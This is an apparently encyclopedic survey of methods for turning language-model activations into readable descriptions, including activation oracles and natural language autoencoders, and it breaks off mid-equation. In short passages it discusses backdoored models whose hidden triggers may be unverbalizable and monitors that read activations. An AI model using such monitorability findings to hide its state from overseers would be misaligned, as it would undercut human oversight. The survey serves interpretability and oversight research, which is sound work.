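# How faithfully machines' internal states can be translated into natural language

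## What it means to put a machine's internal state into words

Machines that make decisions hold their working information as numbers. A navigation system may hold the probability that a route ends in a collision, a chess engine may hold a score for the position on the board, and a language model may hold several thousand numbers for every word it processes. Here, a translator is any component that turns such an internal state into sentences a person can read. A translation is faithful to the extent that its sentences are true of the state and leave out nothing that matters.

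A sentence describing a single probability is easy to check, because anyone can compare it with the number. Most recent research deals with the harder case of language models, whose internal numbers are unlabeled.

### The numbers inside a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The pieces, which may be whole words or fragments of words, go by the name of tokens. Inside the model each token passes through a stack of layers. Every position in the text has its own running list of numbers, and each layer reads these lists and adds to them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) writes the work of layer $\ell$ as

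$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the lists after that layer. The attention module, Attn, mostly carries information across from other positions in the text. The MLP block then transforms what it finds at each position separately ($h'_\ell$ is the running total once attention has made its addition). The list at one layer and one position is an activation. It depends only on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed.

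A single entry in the list seldom has a meaning of its own, because individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of many entries. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled examples to detect one chosen property of an activation, such as whether the sentence so far is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without anyone choosing the properties in advance, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a direction is most active and labels it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training rewards accurate rebuilding, regardless of whether anyone can interpret the directions.

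A verbalizer is a language model modified to take activations from another model (the target model) as input and produce prose rather than scores or labels. An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder joins a verbalizer to a reconstructor, a second model that tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such pairs at Anthropic for several of the company's Claude models. They acknowledge that a verbalizer can draw inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes, a risk that is presumably smaller for probes and sparse autoencoders because they apply simple linear operations.

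### Instructions in, reports out

Language can carry instructions to a machine and reports on its internal state back to a person. An instruction may be a passenger's destination, or a researcher's sentence that software converts into a vector to steer a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a component that turns text into activations a "writer" and one that turns activations into text a "reader".

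Reports of a machine's internal state, the subject here, are harder to check than commands given to a machine. Someone who tells a car to stop can watch whether it stops, but someone who reads that the car expects a collision sees only that sentence and not the internal state it describes.

An early attempt at such reports, *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), studied pairs of artificial agents in a simulated driving game, where they had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The agents coordinated by exchanging vectors in a code that had emerged during training. They might have been sending their coordinates at every step, or signalling only when they entered and left the crossing. Either scheme prevents collisions, so their success did not show which one they used. The researchers matched each vector with a phrase from people playing the same game, choosing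 the phrase that would give a listener the most similar belief about the sender's situation.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Work on explaining AI systems often ran two qualities together until Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping them apart. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, their word for roughly what fidelity means here, is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning process that the model really went through. ("Fidelity" also has a narrower meaning in that literature: the share of cases in which a simple stand-in model makes the same prediction as the original.)

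An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. Suppose developers attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. It learns to produce the reasons a person would have given, but nothing in the training ties those reasons to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason for it, and believes that the reason is the model's own. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, because the judge would at least have questioned a reason that looked odd.

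Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help establish faithfulness. Raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Usefulness is also an unreliable guide. They describe an imaginary system that claims to highlight the words a model relied on, but highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as an account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so some loss is certain, and the practical question is how much is lost and on which inputs.

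Psychologists have found the same problem in people. In a 2005 experiment described by Šekrst and Geld, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then on some trials secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these reports and explanations of real choices. The researchers could identify the false reports only because they had independently recorded the original choice, and no such record exists for most claims about the inside of a language model.

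### Omission and confabulation

A description of an internal state can be unfaithful because it leaves out something that matters (omission) or because it includes a fluent, specific claim that nothing in the state or the input supports (confabulation). Omission reduces a description's completeness and confabulation reduces its soundness, to use an older pair of terms. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) names soundness and completeness as the usual two measures of an explanation's fidelity, and the survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) uses the same two.

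Writers differ on whether omitting detail makes an explanation less faithful. According to *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), it makes the explanation less complete but no less faithful, provided that what remains is true. A definition that counts omissions against fidelity suits the study of internal states better, because a reader who acts on a true but incomplete description can go as badly wrong as one who acts on a false description.

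A description of a machine's internal state can leave things out because of the interface that carries it. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) connects a language model to a chess engine through a text interface, which passes on the engine's headline assessment of a position and discards the rest of its internal state, even if it bears on the next move. Things may also be left out because the state itself is hard to put into words. Barez and colleagues note that a network can hold a concept for which people have no word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", and mention models with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger for some behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even where other techniques can detect it.

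*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of confabulation. The source text gives Jonn Hart as a singer's stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the singer's real name. A verbalizer reading an activation from that text produced a description that gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage concerns a person's real name, but the verbalizer invented all three names.

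A translator could avoid confabulation entirely by committing itself to nothing. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation. To penalise such emptiness, Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measures how informative a description $c$ is by

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of all activations of which $c$ is true. A description that fits everything scores zero, and the score rises as the description fits fewer states. Each added detail therefore makes a description more informative if it is true, and gives it one more way to be false.

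### What a description can be true of

Descriptions of a model's state mix claims about different things. Denamganaï sorts these claims by what makes them true: the conversation the model was given, the activation alone, or the computation as a whole, including the model's plans and intentions. For example, "The user asks about trademark compliance" is about the input, "This activation encodes the topic of trademarks" is about the state, and "The model is hedging because it expects a legal dispute" is about the process that produces the behaviour.

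Readers can check only the claim about the user against the transcript, because the transcript is what that claim describes. The other claims have no comparable document, and confirming what an activation encodes would require a way of reading activations that is already known to be reliable, which is what the translator is meant to provide. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, acknowledges that invented details are easy to catch by checking the original text, while claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify.

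A claim can be true of the conversation but false of the activation, because an activation need not retain every detail of its input. A claim can also be right about the activation when the text doesn't support it. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of its activations had referred to Russian from early in the message, before the model reached any plausible cue for it, such as the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data that would explain the fixation. The claim "the user is Russian" therefore had no support in the text up to that point, but was probably right about the model's state.

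Saying what an internal state does in a model's processing requires more evidence than identifying the state. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented description that begins by saying a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and ends by calling it the model's decision to break bad news gently. Someone could fully verify the first claim without learning anything about the second. To test a claim about what a state does, researchers have to change the state and watch the output. In one experiment Šekrst and Geld cite, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the US state containing Dallas, and a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the experimenters replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Barez and colleagues apply the same standard to probes, which show that information is present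 but don't explain the mechanism without a causal test.

Researchers can mean different things when they call a description faithful, and some intend only part of the range of claims the word can cover. For example, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the word for individual claims that are true of the activation and grounded in it, and expressly excludes whether the text describes the model's later computation.

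### Privileged information

A reader may learn nothing about the target model from a correct description. Philosophers call knowledge of an agent's state privileged when outsiders cannot observe that state directly. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models, where information is privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting the internals but not through black-box access, such as prompting. Information already in the input text is not privileged, since anyone can read it.

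Their example concerns a person named Alice. The target model reads a text about her, and a researcher asks the verbalizer which country she comes from. If the text names the country, a correct answer merely repeats the input. If it does not, the target model may have learned the country in training and may represent it while reading her name, and the verbalizer can then take the answer from the activation. The verbalizer may also recover only her name from the activation and supply the country from what it learned about Alice in its own training. The answer is the same in all three cases, so its correctness does not show where it came from. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities by teaching target models facts about invented people, one of several tests that plant knowledge for this purpose.

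The idea also shows when a translator can be worth using. Denamganaï argues that a monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations can outperform one that reads the transcript alone only on claims that the transcript leaves open. These are also the claims that nobody can verify from the transcript.

### A collision probability of 0.30

Suppose a navigation agent holds one number about the road ahead, a collision probability of 0.30, and a passenger asks about the route.

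"A collision is possible" is sound because the agent's state supports everything it says. But it omits the size of the risk, and would be equally true at a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. If the agent's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sentence fits practically every state, so its informativeness is close to zero. "The chance of a collision is between 25 and 35 per cent" fits one state in ten, so its informativeness is $-\log_2 0.1$, or about 3.3 bits. A passenger who could take a second route with a 0.05 chance of collision needs that extra information to compare the two routes.

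"The route is safe" is unsound as well as incomplete, because it omits the risk and makes a claim that is false given the number. It could still lead to the right action if every other route is worse and the passenger ought to go. Andreas and colleagues considered a similar translation in a game where the listener has to pull a lever according to a shape's size. One language has a word for "hexagon", while the other has only "few sides" and "many sides". Translating "hexagon" as "few sides" makes the listener pull the correct lever but gives them a false belief about the shape. The researchers chose to preserve belief, because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

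The first half of "A collision is possible because of ice" is as sound as the plain warning, and just as incomplete. The full sentence may also be the most convincing of the replies, because it is the only one that gives a reason. But that reason cannot come from the probability alone, which contains no cause. If no sensor reading or other part of the agent's state indicates ice, the reason is a confabulation, and a translator built on a language model could easily produce it from general knowledge about winter roads. If the sensor log does record ice, the reply is right about the input, but "because" is still a claim about how the agent produced its estimate. An engineer could test that claim by removing the ice reading and running the estimate again. A fall from 0.30 to 0.05 would support the claim. If the estimate stays at 0.30, the ice reading did not produce it.

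## How the translators are built and trained

A programmer can write a fixed template to put a collision probability into words, but not for the unlabelled numbers inside a language model. Researchers therefore translate those numbers with another language model, usually a copy of the target model, which already writes fluent English and has some ability to interpret its own internal vectors.

Teaching the copy to do this well is difficult because no dataset pairs activations with correct descriptions of them. The designs differ mostly in how they work without such a dataset. The simplest use no training. The others take their labels from the text that the target model processed, from what the target model did next, or from the activation itself.

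### Patching an activation into a prompt

A language model looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, before its first layer. Researchers can overwrite that vector, or the activation at any later layer, while the model runs, which they call patching. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used patching to make models describe their own states. They ran the target model on a text and copied one activation. Then they started a second run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and put the copied activation in place of X. The text the model wrote next was the description.

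If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of the first run, and a bar marks the second run, the operation is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The user chooses the second prompt, the model that runs it, the position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ where the activation is inserted, and the function $f$. When the same model produces the activation and runs the second prompt, $f$ can leave the activation unchanged. When the activation comes from a smaller model and a larger one runs the second prompt, $f$ may have to convert the activation to the larger model's internal format, and researchers have to fit that conversion to data.

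The kind of answer depends largely on the prompt. "The capital of X is" tends to produce the name of a city. A prompt made of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, tends to produce a single token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt for describing entities to translate a model's internal state at the last token of "Alexander the Great", layer by layer. The output described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great.

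The second run never receives the original text, so information from that text can reach it only through the activation. But the layers after the insertion can add information that the activation didn't contain, as a verbalizer might in the example of Alice's country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the later layers.

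In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a closely related method at about the same time, working mainly with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. Their prompt contains a user message of five placeholder tokens, followed by the start of the assistant's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3, the software replaces all five placeholders with the activation, and the model continues the reply by summarising a message that contains only that activation.

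Language models tend to keep writing once they have started, so a summary may run on past what the activation supports. An activation for Mount Everest might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", where only the first two words come from the activation. To separate them, Chen and colleagues score each word $t_i$ of the output by

$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

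where $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the output so far, and $h$ is the inserted activation. The second term is the word's probability when the placeholders stay as they were. "Everest" should score high, because the model would hardly write it without the activation. "Tourist" should score close to zero, because the words before it already make it likely. A high score shows that a word depends on the activation, which is weaker than showing that the word is true. An invented surname can score high if the activation signals that some surname belongs there.

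Neither method needs labels, and both work on any model whose activations a researcher can access. But a vector from the middle of a network differs from the vectors that early layers normally receive. The copy has never processed such an input, so its output is often unreliable.

### Training on questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) dealt with the unfamiliar input by training the copy on it. They needed questions about activations with known answers, which they got by controlling what the target model processed.

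In a typical example, the instruction "Imagine you are a pirate" is followed by the request "What color is the sky?" and the reply "It be blue, matey." OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the instructions, expanded them into dialogues and wrote questions with answers, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The training software then patches the target model's activations from the dialogue into the copy, in front of the question, and adjusts the copy to make the written answer more likely. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Pan and colleagues used 16,732 examples: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about facts given in the prompt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they read activations at layer 15 and inserted them at layer 0, which left the copy as many layers as possible to process them.

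If the copy receives the activations of the words "you are a pirate", it can do this task just by recovering the word "pirate" from them. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes withheld those activations and supplied only the ones from the request about the sky. These still carry traces of the instruction, because the attention modules move information forward from earlier positions.

The labels come from o1-preview, which read the text but had no access to activations. They correctly describe the target model's state only if that model followed the instruction. Because it did not always do this, Pan and colleagues strengthened the wording of the instructions and, for some of the data, had a more capable model write the whole dialogue, including the reply.

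Activation oracles extend the same method to a wider range of questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5. An oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer, one question mark for each activation as a placeholder, and then a question in plain English. After an early layer, the software adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

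$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The fraction scales the activation to length 1, and the factor in front gives it the length of the vector it is added to. This puts activations from any layer on the same scale, along with other vectors, such as the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to the placeholder's vector because replacing the placeholder's vector made the activations grow excessively during training.

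The training data, about a million examples, came from three kinds of task:

- Questions about instructions, taken from Pan and colleagues.
- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" for a film review. The datasets supply the answers.
- Context prediction. The oracle receives the activations of between 1 and 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. The text itself supplies the answer, so any corpus can provide more examples.

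The software takes activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. Training took 10 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the later H200 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Karvonen and colleagues then applied each oracle, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of its target model that had not been part of its training.

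Later work kept the architecture but changed the training questions. According to *building better activation oracles*, the LatentQA questions concern details of a prompt, many of which an activation may not retain, so an oracle learns to guess. The new questions are based on the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits this text in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from their activations. The label comes from what the target model went on to write.

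The same project supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once, trained on text that the target model had generated, and doubled the strength of the injected vector. Its team judged that these changes increased capability marginally and reduced vagueness substantially. The team could not cleanly separate the effect of using the target model's own text, because the new questions also used such text.

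*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) follows a method by Choi and colleagues that uses every layer. Activations from each layer of the target model go into the corresponding layer of an oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B. Training runs for 4,500 steps of 64 examples, or 288,000 examples in all. In 37.5 per cent of the training mix, the oracle answers questions on the target model's assumptions about its user, and in another 37.5 per cent it predicts the surrounding web text. It predicts the target model's response in 20 per cent and the next step of the target model's chain of thought in the remaining 5 per cent.

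### Answers routed through a sparse set of concepts

An oracle's answer comes with no indication of which part of the activation produced it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a narrow channel between the activation and the model that answers. An encoder compares each activation $a$ with a dictionary of 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps the 16 that respond most strongly:

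$$a' = W_{\text{emb}} \, \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the dictionary, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is an offset for each concept, and TopK sets all but the 16 largest responses to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ then maps the result to $a'$, a vector of the original size. The decoder is again a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, and it receives only $a'$ and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

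Pretraining uses ordinary web text and needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut passages into three stretches of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first two stretches, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle one, and the decoder predicts the third. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce prediction errors. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts ended up unused. Adding a training term that moves unused concepts towards the activations they most closely match kept more than 90 per cent of all concepts in use.

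In a second stage, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about the target model's beliefs, such as what it assumes about the user's marital status. The dataset takes its labels from the target model's answers to several questions after each conversation, and includes only conversations where those answers consistently implied the same attribute. These labels are noisy, but unlike LatentQA's, they describe the target model rather than the text.

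A researcher can trace an answer back to the active concepts and read a short description of each. Another model writes these descriptions, as is done for sparse autoencoders, and they can be cryptic. In one example, the decoder had to say which gender the target model assumed for a user with male-pattern genetic predispositions, and the relevant concepts were "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". The reader has to infer that the male names represent maleness. The decoder is also a complete language model, so it can still add its own knowledge to what it receives through the narrow channel.

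### Rebuilding the activation from its description

The training labels described so far come from a text, a dataset or a piece of behaviour rather than from the activation itself. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use the activation as its own label. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced NLAs in May 2026, credit Chalnev with independently reaching nearly the same design, under the name Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Cycle consistency is the idea that a sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original. Chalnev's system also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and trains them first with supervised learning, then with reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente's team at Anthropic applied the method to much larger models and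 used it in audits.

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to write four or five snippets of text that describe the meaning of a vector, and a placeholder for the vector. The software scales the activation to length 1, multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$ and replaces the placeholder's embedding with the result. The verbalizer then writes its description token by token.

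The constant $\alpha$ matters a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a range of values and compared training on correct descriptions with training on shuffled ones. A large difference between the two means that the model is using information from the activation. As a rule of thumb, they set $\alpha$ near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is far longer than a typical embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. Replacing the embedding may not be the best way to insert an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found informally that a learned transformation of the vector worked slightly better, and *building better activation oracles* reports, without a formal comparison, that every run on Qwen3-8B with NLA-style replacement did worse than addition.

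The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. Its only input is the description, placed inside a fixed prompt. A learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into $\hat h$, an estimate of the original activation.

### The warm start

Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed a mid-layer activation in the position of an embedding. Some early runs that began with two untrained copies ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

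The researchers cut passages off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. They give Claude the truncated passage and ask it to summarize the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, concentrating on what such a model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

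Given a passage that breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude wrote in its summary that the name needs completing, that the narrative is moving on to a cabinet meeting the following day, and that the style is that of a formal chronicle. These are sensible guesses about what a reader would have in mind, but Claude made them from the text alone, so the verbalizer first learns what another model expects an activation to contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary documents rather than conversations with an assistant.

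The warm start has a lasting effect on the verbalizer's descriptions. Like the summaries, the finished verbalizer's descriptions are short paragraphs with topic headings. Denamganaï recounts an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and varied only the descriptions used in the warm start. With plausible starting descriptions, the plausibility rate fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. With implausible ones, it rose from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap but left a tenfold difference due to the starting descriptions.

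### The loss and the reinforcement-learning loop

After the warm start, the two models train together to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $AV$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is a description the verbalizer produces, and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The formula contains no term for the description's truth or readability.

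A raw error is hard to interpret, because activations at some layers vary more than at others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Suppose that guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.80 and the NLA gives one of 0.24. The FVE is then $1 - 0.24/0.80 = 0.70$. An NLA that did no better than the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.70 means that the reconstruction removes 70 per cent of the squared error. It does not mean that 70 per cent of the description is true. The warm start alone typically yields an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which in this example would mean an error between 0.48 and 0.56.

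In each training step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. It estimates each activation from its description, and its weights are updated to bring the estimate closer to the original activation.

The verbalizer cannot learn in the same way, because it samples its words and the error cannot pass back smoothly through sampling. It learns by reinforcement instead, with the negative of the squared error as its reward. For the NLAs of openly available models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the GRPO algorithm, which compares several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and has little effect on the other two. Each update to the verbalizer treats the reconstructor as fixed, although the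 reconstructor also changes from one step to the next.

One of the two remaining adjustments to the training method penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its starting style. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it compares the verbalizer's current word choices with its earlier ones. Together with the warm start, the penalty keeps the descriptions readable.

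The other is a logarithm applied to the error when computing the reward, so that halving an error raises the reward by the same amount whether the error was large or small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced it because Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has a few activations of extreme length. Scaling every activation to length 1 has since removed that problem. Informal trials suggest that training without the logarithm is slower but gives better-written descriptions at the same FVE.

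The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 finished between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours. The activation oracle for a Llama model more than twice the size took 90 hours on H200 chips.

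Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Each activation's description is about 500 tokens long, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and in long transcripts they apply the verbalizer only to selected passages.

A finished verbalizer can also be fine-tuned into an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers for Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA questions, and the resulting oracles beat one trained on those questions alone. But more reinforcement learning before this fine-tuning did not consistently help. Training the model beforehand only to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before the activation takes less compute and often worked about as well.

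### More layers, more positions and longer stretches of text

The original NLA works from one activation at one layer, so the verbalizer may miss information at other layers or a few words earlier. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) widened the input. Its target model is Qwen3-8B, and its baseline is an NLA for layer 24, trained for 500 rounds with 256 activations per round and eight descriptions per activation.

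Their multilayer version gives the verbalizer 28 activations from the same position, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still has to recover only the layer 24 activation, because having it recover more layers brought no clear benefit. The verbalizer can therefore mention a concept that appears only at layer 12, but it is rewarded for doing so only if that helps the reconstructor recover the layer 24 activation.

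A second change brings in earlier positions. An attention layer compares the current activation with every activation before it at layer 24 and blends them into one extra vector:

$$z(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\tau\, \hat q\, \hat K^{\top}\right) V$$

In this formula $\hat q$ is the current activation scaled to length 1, and $\hat K$ and $V$ are learned transformations of the earlier activations, with $\hat K$ also scaled to length 1. The softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The learned number $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest matches. The verbalizer receives the result as a twenty-ninth slot.

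Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive positions directly, but it began to copy the source text. Its descriptions contained, on average, a run of 11.2 consecutive tokens from that text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. Copying helps reconstruction because a reconstructor can reach an FVE of 0.64 from the last 12 tokens of a text alone.

The third change addresses cost. Instead of describing every token, a multiscale NLA can describe the average of a window of $w$ activations:

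$$\frac{u_{t-w+1} + \cdots + u_{t}}{w}$$

Here $u_t$ is the activation at position $t$, scaled to length 1, and the software takes this average separately for each layer in the stack. With windows of 64 tokens, 157 descriptions cover a transcript of 10,000 tokens. In training, three quarters of the examples have a window of one token and the rest have windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256. Averaging strengthens features that persist across the window and weakens those that appear at only one position, so the right width depends on what the reader is looking for.

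The version Bazzani and Mossing call their improved NLA combines the stack of layers with the blended earlier positions and leaves out the windows. Its training ends with a short phase in which another model rewards true claims about the text.

### Other designs from the second half of 2026

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. When an oracle gives a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether it failed to find the information or found it and then reasoned badly. The paper's system, AVPO, first reconstructs the source text as well as it can from a single activation, and a person can inspect the result. A second model then answers questions from that reconstruction, without access to the activation or the original text.

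The first stage of training uses the activation at the last token of a passage of up to 64 tokens. An adapter converts it into 64 vectors that a language model can accept in place of embeddings, and the model learns to reproduce the passage. Because the adapter handles the conversion, this model can be small and come from a different family than the model that produced the activation. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to translate activations from Llama and Mistral models with 8 and 24 billion.

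Plain imitation gives every token equal weight, so a wrong date is penalised no more than a wrong "the". The next phase therefore samples eight reconstructions of each passage and scores them. The score combines how well a model can answer a question about the gist from the reconstruction, how well it can answer one about a detail, and how closely the proper nouns and numbers match the original. Direct preference optimisation then trains the system to favour high-scoring reconstructions over low-scoring ones, for up to six rounds.

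Qwen3-32B both supplies the question-based scores in training and judges the main results, so part of the measured gain may reflect that model's preferences. The labels also limit AVPO to what is in the input. When Claude Opus 4.6 mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian, a translator trained this way would have scored lower for reporting the mistake, because the word "Russian" did not appear in the text.

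Zhao and colleagues describe HARP, a related system that trains no verbalizer. It looks up similar vectors in a large database of stored activations, and a language model with access to tools composes the description. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reverses the verbalizer's process by going from text to activations. It generates candidate phrases, derives a direction in activation space from the text of each one, and ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the activation. Its output is a ranking of short phrases, with no free text that could add invented details.

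Some projects use an existing NLA but change its input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) feeds the verbalizer the difference between two activations, such as a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, to describe what the fine-tuning changed. An NLA built for the original model loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model, so researchers can reuse it to compare them. They can also train it further on related tasks to improve these comparisons.

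*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes RECAP, a method that changes the target model instead of the translator. RECAP attaches linear probes to the target model's activations and trains them together with the model on external labels, so that the model represents the labelled facts in a form the probes can read. Anyone can then check a description's claim about one of those facts against the matching probe. However, the developer has to choose the facts in advance and retrain the model, so RECAP doesn't help with a model that someone else has already finished.

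## Theory: what each training objective rewards

Training moves a translator towards whatever descriptions score best. Better training should produce better descriptions when only true ones can earn the best score. But if false ones can earn it too, a high score shows only that training worked, and something else has to keep the descriptions true. One of the oldest objectives researchers have tried comes closest to requiring truth, but it works only in simple games.

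### Matching a listener's beliefs

Andreas and colleagues start from an idea in semantics: two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs. In their driving game, a listener in situation $x_b$ receives a message $z$ from a car it cannot see. What the listener should now believe about the other car's situation, $x_a$, follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a', x_b)}$$

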